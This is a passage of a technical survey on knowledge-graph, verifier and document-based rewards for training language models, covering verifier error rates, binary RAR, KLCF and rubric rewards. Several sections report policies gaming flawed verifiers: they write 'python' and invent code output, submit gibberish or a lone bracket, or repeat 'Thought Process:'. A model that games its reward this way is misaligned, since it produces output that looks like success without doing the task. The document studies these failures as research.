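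### RLKGF with half the links missing

A single triple can greatly change a graph reward. In the toy graph of enteritis and rhinitis, "enteritis" earned about 0.86 for a child with fever and diarrhoea. If "enteritis, causes, diarrhoea" is missing, each disease has fever and one other symptom, so both answers earn 0.5 and the policy learns nothing. If the graph also contains the false triple "rhinitis, causes, diarrhoea", it links diarrhoea to rhinitis instead of enteritis, and "rhinitis" earns 0.86.

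Yan and colleagues tested the effect of gaps by running RLKGF on DXY with an outside graph, the general medical graph of Li and colleagues. It contained 52.7% of the disease–symptom triples in DXY, and accuracy was 52.4%. The best model trained with the full graph had reached 73.1%. The results by disease were:

| Disease | Share of DXY's triples in the outside graph (%) | Diagnostic accuracy (%) |
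|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Allergic rhinitis | 62.5 | 88.9 |
| Pneumonia | 55.2 | 29.4 |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Children's diarrhoea | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| All | 52.7 | 52.4 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is significantly lower for diseases with lower coverage. Coverage and accuracy do tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.68. But with only five diseases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in five. Pneumonia also goes against the pattern, with better coverage than hand, foot and mouth disease but much lower accuracy.

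The test set probably has only about 20 patients per disease. The pneumonia figure, for example, is consistent with 5 correct diagnoses out of 17, which gives a 95% interval from 13% to 53%. Pneumonia may also be hard to diagnose with any graph, because it shares symptoms such as cough and fever with upper respiratory infection. The paper doesn't report accuracy by disease with the full graph, which would show whether this is so. Uneven gaps in the outside graph could also be the problem. It covers upper respiratory infection much better than pneumonia, which could make the reward favour the wrong disease.

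The overall drop is also hard to measure, because the paper does not say which model scored 52.4%, or whether the graph made these diagnoses without a language model. The loss is 21 percentage points compared with the best trained model and 30 compared with the full graph's own diagnoses. But four of the seven models trained with the full graph scored below 52.4%, so there may be no loss for an average model.

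The reference triples probably come from counting DXY's cases, so some of the "missing" links may be coincidences that a medical graph should not contain. The coverage figure also does not account for any false links in the outside graph. Gaps very likely lower accuracy, given how the formula works, but these five rows are weak evidence of how much.

Gaps in the graph should do even more harm to rewards that depend on complete paths. If a graph contains 52.7% of the relevant triples and the gaps are independent, it contains only 28% of two-hop paths and 15% of three-hop paths.

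### A controlled test in a gridworld

A better test would damage one graph by known amounts and train the same learner on each version. Syed (2026) did this in *The Mechanism Matters*, using small simulated worlds instead of language models. In the main task, an agent in a grid of squares must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It receives a reward only at the end. Three triples matter: the agent can pick up the key, the key opens the door, and the door blocks the goal.

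Syed used this knowledge for *reward shaping*, in which the agent receives extra reward when it picks up the key or sees the open door or the goal, provided the graph contains the relevant triple. Syed also used it for *action masking*, in which the program blocks the agent from picking up or opening an object unless the graph shows that the action applies to it. Adding facts from the graph to the agent's observations had little effect.

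The score is the area under the learning curve, which is higher if the agent learns sooner and more reliably. Over 30 runs with PPO, it was 0.39 without a graph, 0.65 with shaping and 0.69 with masking. Syed then shuffled the graph, keeping the number of triples but pairing heads with the wrong tails. The score fell to 0.45 with shaping and 0.34 with masking, so the benefit came from the facts in the graph and not just from having more rewards or fewer actions.

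In a second experiment, with 15 runs per setting, Syed kept zero to three of the relevant triples and either left them correct or gave them wrong tails. The score without a graph was again 0.39.

| Relevant triples kept | Shaping, correct | Shaping, corrupted | Masking, correct | Masking, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
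| 3 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Masking was best with a complete and correct graph but worse than no graph in every other case. Shaping helped even with one triple and did no clear harm with a corrupted graph. Masking did worse with incomplete or corrupted graphs because it blocked actions that the agent needed. It never did so with all three correct triples, but with two it blocked 29% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. With corrupted triples it blocked 82%, although it forbade fewer actions overall.

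Syed also tried a softer mask, which only makes the doubtful actions less likely. With one correct triple, 47% of runs solved the task, up from 30% under the hard mask. With two correct triples, the success rate rose from 45% to 67%, but with all three it fell from 100% to 89%. With corrupted triples, it was still only 10%.

Shaping can stop some learners from finding the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Tabular Q-learning, a simpler method that stores a value for each situation and action, solved the task in 53% of runs without shaping, but in at most 2% with shaping from a correct graph, however small Syed made the extra reward.

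Syed's test on real medical data found no effect from adding the graph. It used records of 16,912 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a UMLS-based graph with 59 concepts and 736 relations. The policy learned only from these records to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. On a scale where survival counts as 15 and death as −15, the policy's estimated value was 8.83 without the graph, 8.79 with added observations and 8.87 with shaping, each with a margin of almost 0.3. Syed did not test masking.

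Only three of the five most relevant concepts had any links in the graph, which Syed suggests could explain the result. This can be only part of the explanation, because two of the three triples still gave roughly half the full benefit of shaping in the gridworld. Estimating a policy's value from old records may also be too imprecise to detect a small improvement.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

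Shaping tolerated a wrong graph in the gridworld partly because of its mathematical form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards that one adds to a task's own reward to speed up learning. Let $\Phi$ be a *potential*, a function that gives every state $s$ a number, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

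$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ is. The sum of the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps shows why, because all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 1 and $\gamma$ is 1. Picking up the key then adds 1 to the reward, and dropping it or finishing the episode while holding it subtracts 1. The agent cannot gain by picking up the key repeatedly, and the extra reward cannot make a useless key worth having.

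Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the agent can earn only once can change which course of action earns the most. KG-Hopper's bonus for searching the graph is of this kind.

The guarantee is not exact in Syed's experiments, because the potential depends on what the agent can see rather than the full state of the world. Syed therefore scored every policy on the original task reward and found no sign of distortion.

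### Why the theorem does not protect language models

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and each new token moves the model to the next state. The theorem could apply to such a model, but the graph rewards described earlier do not have the form it requires.

In RLKGF, the graph's score is the whole reward, so there is no other task reward to preserve. The theorem does not cover errors in the reward that defines the task.

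*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* uses a separate reward for the correct answer, but the policy also keeps the path reward at the end. This can change which answer earns the most reward. In the rotavirus example, a wrong answer could earn more than a right one by mentioning more of the path's words.

A program could turn the path reward into potential-based shaping by rewarding the policy for each path word as it appears and subtracting the whole amount at the end. Every answer to a question would then receive the same total from the graph. GRPO uses only the differences between these totals, so the graph's contribution would cancel out, making it safe but ineffective. It could make a difference only with an algorithm that assigns credit within an answer, such as PPO with a critic.

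Two other papers propose potential-based rewards for language models. *RED* (2024) spreads a reward model's score for a complete answer over its tokens, and *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests using a model of answer length as the potential. Both methods preserve the optimal policy of an existing reward, so they don't correct any mistakes in that reward. *Length Value Model* warns that this guarantee no longer applies if the potential changes while the policy trains.

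A developer who has reliable diagnoses could use a graph in the same way, to guide training, and the graph's errors would not change which final answer is best. RLKGF is meant for developers who lack such diagnoses, so the graph has to define which answers are good.

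## What can programs and reference documents check?

RLKGF needs a graph because its questions come without known diagnoses. Other answers can be checked more directly. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer or run a piece of code, and a language model can compare a statement with a guideline. Developers have trained on program checks for longer than on graphs, so researchers know more about how often program checks go wrong.

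### What a pass guarantees

In *answer matching*, the policy puts its final answer between agreed markers. A program extracts the answer, removes differences of notation and compares it with a stored reference as text, algebraically, or numerically within a tolerance. A pass shows only that the two answers match under these rules. The reference could still be wrong, and the policy could have reached its answer through bad reasoning. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) illustrates the second problem. It examines 105 solutions to graduate-level science questions, each certified by a proof-step checker. A language model acting as auditor rejected the reasoning in 34 of the solutions, 25 of which had the right final answer. No person checked the auditor's verdicts, so the true number of faulty solutions may differ.

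*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program that passes may still be wrong on other inputs. Suppose a function meant to recognise leap years is tested on 2023, 2024 and 2028. If it only checks whether the year is divisible by four, it passes all three tests but wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

Format and instruction checks can be exact because the program tests the requirement itself. If a user wants three warning signs in under 100 words, a program can count the items and words. It can't verify that the items are warning signs, so developers usually combine such checks with another reward, as in K2V and KG-Hopper.

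A simulator tests a design by calculating how it would behave. A pass means the design meets the stated limits in the simulation. The real part may behave differently, and the limits may leave out something an engineer cares about, such as cost. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents in engineering software, also tests its own checkers. After repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and 85 alternative ones, so they allow more than one design. The faulty submissions used to test them were empty or reported figures without the design itself, so they were easy to reject.

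Programs have a harder time judging outputs that are close to the reference but don't match it exactly. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators reviewed 200 decisions by a program that compares scientific outputs with reference outputs. The program had wrongly accepted two circuit results that were off by one unit, because the difference was within its tolerance. It had also rejected six surfaces that had the right shape but a different mesh.

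### Proof checkers

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

The formal statement may still differ from the intended problem. For example, mathematicians have long conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly adds the condition that the number is less than 4, no such number exists, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five collections of Lean problems for faults like this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked proof of the fault. Some statements were trivially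 true, and others were impossible to prove.

Proof checking can also be used for ordinary maths questions that have no answer key. In JURY-RL, a 2026 method that Gupta and Joshi include in their review, the policy answers a question several times. A pipeline translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. The answer counts as correct if the proof succeeds. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The translation remains the weak point, since only 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were right.

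In software, a proof can also pass the verifier without solving the intended problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a policy to write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification. Before scoring a submission, an audit checks that the policy has not narrowed the specification or added a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. A submission that fails the audit gets the same score as one the verifier rejects. Some submissions failed this audit during training, so using the verifier alone would have rewarded unproved programs.

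### How often do verifiers err?

Answer-matching programs seldom accept wrong answers, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They compared the programs' verdicts with GPT-4o's, which had agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the accepted answers were right, but the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% on the hardest dataset and fewer than 60% in general science. Such a program may reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours". Stronger models wrote more right answers that the programs failed to recognise.

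Many of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and gave the results to four checkers, whose acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough. Another checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it rejected 1,001 in place of 1,000 but accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000. Xin produced these variants by rule, so real answers will fail at different rates.

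In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The checker must have wrongly rejected a smaller share of all correct answers.

Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a stricter set rejected, though only about half of these programs turned out to be wrong. A deliberate search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. Having a language model write better tests is not a reliable solution, since 61.9% of such tests in the same audit were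 defective and rejected the correct repair.

A language model can also serve as the verifier. It may correctly accept 180 minutes as equal to 3 hours, but it makes errors that a program would not. On the benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Results depend on the model and the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model verifier helps training most when answers are hard to compare by rule.

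### What do errors do to the reward?

Suppose the policy is right with probability $a$. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$ and rejects a right one with probability $m$. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the expected reward is

$$q = a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + J a, \qquad J = 1 - f - m$$

With no errors, $q$ equals the accuracy $a$. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, the numbers change as follows:

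| Policy's accuracy | Expected reward | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 5% |

The reward overstates the policy's accuracy, most of all on questions it usually gets wrong. It also understates improvement in accuracy, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 adds only 0.24 to the reward.

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $f$ and leaves the slope $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

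$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

At an accuracy of 0.1, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 3.33. Accepting 20% of wrong answers reduces the gap to 1.78, while rejecting 20% of right answers reduces it only to 2.95. False acceptances therefore do much more harm than false rejections on hard questions. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python with $J$ at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

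According to this theory, training reaches the same final accuracy as long as $J$ is above zero, but takes more steps, roughly twice as many at $J = 0.5$. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. The result assumes that errors are random, so the policy can't learn to cause or avoid them.

Real verifiers' errors usually follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier while training small models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every right answer that used a certain formatting symbol also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid the symbol. But when the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, nearly every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

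The worst result came from a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began to write code and invent its output instead of doing the sum, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model could say it and still do the sum, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues stress that a low error rate before training does not rule out a collapse. A developer also has to know which wrong answers the verifier accepts and whether the policy can learn to write them.

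Errors in ordinary verifiers have similar effects, from slower learning to collapse. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the rule-based checker rejected all eight sampled answers for 50% of early questions, while language models rejected all eight for only 35%. In the 15% of questions where only the checker rejected every answer, all eight got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them even though the policy could sometimes solve them. Xu and colleagues added a small language model to recheck the answers the checker rejected, which raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

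Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points in a similar way. A second model, trained specifically to verify answers, was more accurate on a fixed test set but worse as a reward, because after about 450 iterations the policy had learned to submit a lone bracket or gibberish. Training eventually collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that with another model verifier, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The weak MBPP tests did less harm, raising the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on held-out programming tasks.

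Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. A gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from a verifier.

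### Checking claims against documents

Most answers in medicine or law are too long for a program to match with a reference answer, so a developer can instead check their statements against trusted texts. In the usual method, a language model splits the answer into claims, a search program finds passages for each claim, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. The reward is the share of supported claims.

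Suppose an answer about the child with enteritis makes four claims, and the search program looks for them in a guideline:

- Rotavirus often causes enteritis in young children (the guideline supports this).
- The child should drink plenty of fluids (supported).
- The illness usually ends within eight days (no passage covers this).
- Antibiotics will shorten it (the guideline contradicts this for viral infections).

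The share of supported claims, a closed-world score, is 2/4. An open-world score that counts only contradictions as errors would be 3/4.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a stricter open-world reward called *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (binary RAR). An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise. The example gets 0 because of its claim about antibiotics. Without that claim it would get 1, even though no passage covers the eight days. An invented detail also passes if nobody has written about it.

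Binary RAR checks each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Before training, the team searched the web for each question, using an existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages for each new answer. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, receives the question, answer and passages and checks for contradictions between the answer and the passages. Checking each answer once is two to four times faster than checking every claim.

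### Fewer errors and more abstentions

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions people had asked OpenAI's models. They compared binary RAR with SFT on the most factual of eight answers and with DPO on pairs of more and less factual answers. They also compared it with two other rewards, a judge model's score for overall quality and VeriScore, which is the share of supported claims. The table shows the 8B model's results in per cent. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests, and the last column also covers knowledge, reasoning and coding.

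| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Mean of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding overall quality made the long answers less accurate. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. On the 8B model, the two document rewards, binary RAR and VeriScore, each cut factual errors in long answers by more than a third, with little difference between them. The difference was larger on the 4B model, where the share of wrong claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

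In short answers, much of the improvement comes from abstaining. An answer of "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. On PopQA, with a prompt that allowed abstention, the trained model declined 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the trained model's accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts. Whether this exchange is good depends on the use, since a doctor would usually prefer an abstention to a wrong dose, but a student making a first guess might not.

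In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly dropped claims it was likely to get wrong.

### Binary or graded scores?

A binary reward gives no partial credit. Suppose four answers make ten claims each, with 0, 1, 3 and 5 errors. If the reward is the share of correct claims, the answers' advantages under GRPO are 1.17, 0.65, −0.39 and −1.43, so training makes the answer with one error more likely. With a binary reward, the first answer's advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four answers contain an error, the binary reward provides no training signal, but the graded reward still gives the best answer the highest advantage.

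The binary reward also creates more pressure to write short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has no errors 21% of the time and one with 14 claims has none 49% of the time, though the expected share of correct claims is 95% for both. A policy can therefore raise a binary reward by writing less, and only the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this. In one test, the policy learned to give short, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001 but not with 0.003. The main 8B run used 0.001, so the right weight seems to vary between models.

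Graded scores led to other shortcuts. The model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer text, because broad statements are easier to support. In the most direct comparison, Chen and colleagues had the same verifier rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a binary verdict, using the same kind of evidence. The policy then learned styles that the verifier scored highly, and it balanced accuracy and general skill less well.

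This favours binary scoring, but the comparison with VeriScore may not be entirely fair. Chen and colleagues planned to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any skill test, yet the 8B VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint would probably have kept more of its skills but been somewhat less factually accurate.

### Rewarding complete answers

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method that rewards an answer for including more of the relevant facts, which neither binary RAR nor the share of supported claims does. The aim is for the policy to state as much as possible of what the starting model already knows, without going beyond it.

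The documents are used before training. The starting model answers each question eight times, one language model extracts the claims, and another compares them with passages from a copy of Wikipedia. After some filtering, the supported claims form a checklist for the question. Supported and refuted claims also train a small truthfulness model that scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

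During training, a model marks each fact on the checklist as stated, contradicted or missing. Let $N_s$, $N_c$ and $N_m$ be the three counts and $\bar{s}$ the average truthfulness score of the answer's claims. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, the factual part of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{N_s}{N_s+N_c+N_m} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{N_s}{N_s+N_c} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}$$

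If an answer states six of ten facts, contradicts one, omits three and has an average score of 0.8, it earns 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.76. "I don't know" contains no claims, so it earns 0 on all three terms, whereas binary RAR would give it the full reward. KLCF also adds rewards for format and length, and a small reward from an ordinary preference reward model to keep answers readable, so it still uses some preference labels.

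Li and colleagues tested KLCF on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for a 14B model that had already gone through SFT. FActScore is another reward, based on the share of claims that are supported. Precision is that same share, recall is a measure of how many supported facts the answer contains, and F1 combines the two. LongWiki, LongFact and Factory are tests of long factual answers.

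| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki F1 | LongFact F1 | Factory F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.507 | 0.175 |
| FActScore | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 |
| KLCF | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 |

Rewarding FActScore alone made the answers more precise but less complete. KLCF improved both, but so did the much simpler change of adding a reward for the number of claims. That version scored almost as high as KLCF on LongFact and slightly higher on Factory, so KLCF's checklist accounts for only part of its advantage over FActScore alone.

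The weights control the trade-off. When Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model on the truthfulness score alone, LongWiki precision reached 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. A judge model rated its LongFact answers better than the base model's only 37% of the time. With all three terms, precision was 0.552, recall was 0.681, and the judge rated the trained model's answers better 95% of the time. These tests measure factual writing and its overall quality, so they are not evidence about skills such as coding, which Chen and colleagues did test.

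KLCF's main practical advantage is speed, because training needs no searches. After 20 hours of preparation, KLCF took 2.0 seconds to score an answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. But the checklist can't include true facts that the starting model never stated. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that training could reinforce the starting model's mistakes, although the comparison with Wikipedia should remove many of them.

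### Documents compared with graphs

Documents cover far more than graphs do because the web contains many facts that nobody has entered as triples. A passage can also include conditions that a triple leaves out, such as the warning against aspirin for children with viral infections. But the verifier can use only the passages that the search finds. Binary RAR also discarded questions with fewer than three usable pages, which probably removed many obscure topics, where models make more factual errors.

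Documents are also easier to keep up to date than graphs, because a developer can replace a guideline without extracting new triples from it. Neither method takes full advantage of this, since Binary RAR stores its pages before training and KLCF uses a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. If a treatment changes, KLCF's developers would have to rebuild the checklists and retrain the truthfulness model, which is no easier than correcting a graph.

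The greatest advantage of a graph is that a program can search it. RLKGF scores a diagnosis without any judge model, at least once entity linking has succeeded. A passage is ordinary text, so something has to read it, and in every method here that is a language model:

| Method | What the documents supply | What a language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Passages for each claim | What the claims are and whether the passages support them |
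| Binary RAR | Passages for the whole answer | Whether anything in the answer contradicts them |
| KLCF | Evidence for the checklist and the truthfulness model, before training | Which claims Wikipedia supports; during training, which facts the answer states and how true each claim seems |

The documents limit what the judge can reasonably conclude, but the judge still decides the verdict. If Qwen3-32B misreads a guideline, binary RAR rewards answers that match the misreading. During training, KLCF does not check the policy's output against the documents directly, but uses models that learned from them or apply a list drawn from them.

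Documents can also inform ordinary preference labels. In *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini read the source material and two answers and chose the better one, producing 35,000 labels for a reward model. This is RLAIF with the documents in the prompt. On 300 pairs, o3-mini and human annotators agreed 81% of the time. When the team showed o3-mini its earlier judgements, it upheld 97% of them. The 97% figure measures only consistency, because a model that misreads a passage may well misread it again.

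## How can expert rules and priors become a reward?

A guideline can show whether a statement is true, but not how much it matters in an answer. For example, one answer about a feverish child may explain the infection well while another warns the parent about dehydration, and both can be accurate. Instead of comparing answers one by one, experts can decide once, before training, which matters more by choosing what goes into a graph, writing rules or criteria, or setting numerical weights. A program can apply some of these decisions by itself, but written criteria usually require a judge model to read every answer.

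### Choices built into a graph

When physicians select the relations in a medical graph, they also decide which paths can earn a reward. For example, enteritis and bowel cancer both affect the intestine. If the graph keeps the relation "located in", a two-hop path connects them, and a reward for short paths may treat one disease as evidence of the other. Physicians can remove every such path by dropping the relation.

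Khatwani and colleagues used relations selected by physicians and kept only seven types of concept, such as symptoms, diseases and injuries. Some of the models they trained on the resulting paths became good at recognising valid paths. This skill transferred only weakly to summarising diagnoses and answering medical questions, so a sensible choice of relations was not enough to teach diagnosis.

UMLS also lacks details that doctors need for a diagnosis, such as thresholds for test results. In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore built graphs from diagnostic guidelines for 25 categories of disease. Some links lead from a medical statement to the diagnosis it supports, and others lead from a general diagnosis to a more specific one, for example from a suspected acute coronary syndrome to a particular type of heart attack. Nine physicians used the graphs to mark the evidence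 for each step in 511 hospital notes, and three senior experts checked their work.

DiReCT is a test, but its scores could also serve as rewards. One score divides the number of observations that both the model and the physicians list by the number that either lists. If the physicians list eight observations and the model lists six, five of which match, the score is 5/9, or 0.56. A language model matches the observations, because the wording of the same finding differs between notes and answers.

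### Translating answers into logic

Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF*, compare answers after translating them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties. "Everyone with enteritis has a fever" becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Enteritis}(x) \rightarrow \text{Fever}(x)\big)$$

A language model translates both the policy's answer and a reference answer into logical formulas. A program then matches the formulas' terms by cosine similarity and treats any pair above 0.6 as related. If a term has several possible matches, the program tries them all and keeps the best one. It then scores how close the two formulas are to equivalent by comparing their truth tables, using a method by Yang and colleagues.

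A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the terms, so enteritis and fever give four combinations. "Enteritis implies fever" is false only for a patient with enteritis and no fever, and "enteritis implies no fever" is false only for a patient with both. The two formulas have the same truth value in the other two combinations, so a direct contradiction still scores 0.5.

Experts could write the reference formulas, but Jiang and Zhu took the preferred answers from a public set of preference labels on helpfulness and safety. Their method replaces the reward model but still needs the labels. The training objective also includes a term that makes the preferred answer more likely.

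DeepSeek-V3 compared answers from Qwen3-1.7B before and after training. The trained model won 22.8% of the comparisons and lost 25.1%, so the training did not help. A model trained with DPO on the same data won 28.7% and lost 17.4%. The logic reward averaged only 0.17 out of 1, and Jiang and Zhu acknowledge that differences in meaning between an answer and its reference can make their logical forms inconsistent. The method worked better for translating sentences into logic, where outputs have a more fixed form than most answers to patients. There it raised the equivalence score from 85.0 after SFT to 87.4.

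### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A judge model can apply a rule to ordinary text without translating it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this approach at OpenAI to teach models when and how to refuse requests. They broke a written policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A judge model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

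$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $r$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on preference labels for helpfulness, so the rules supplement RLHF.

Other rules rank combinations of statements. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above compliance. Mu and colleagues had a model write examples of each kind and fitted the weights $w_i$ to reproduce the ranking. For each pair, the loss was

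$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big)$$

If the better answer scores 2.4 and the worse one 2.0, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. The researchers labelled only 518 answers themselves to tune the judge's prompts.

In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%. The rules gave a better balance, though a developer who cannot accept any unsafe answers might prefer the human labels.

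### How a rubric becomes a number

Mu and colleagues' rules describe types of request. A *rubric* for a single question can also include the facts that a good answer to that question needs. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, giving $c_j$ a value of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

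$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They call this *explicit aggregation*. Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The table applies these weights to two answers about the child with enteritis.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names enteritis as the likely cause | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
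| Lists signs that need urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending antibiotics | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the infection spreads | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward with these weights** | | **0.86** | **0.76** |
| **Reward with equal weights** | | **0.67** | **0.83** |

Answer A scores 3.6 out of 4.2 points, more than answer B. But A meets four of the six criteria, and with equal weights it would score lower than B, which never tells the parent when to seek help. Changing the weights therefore reverses which answer training makes more likely.

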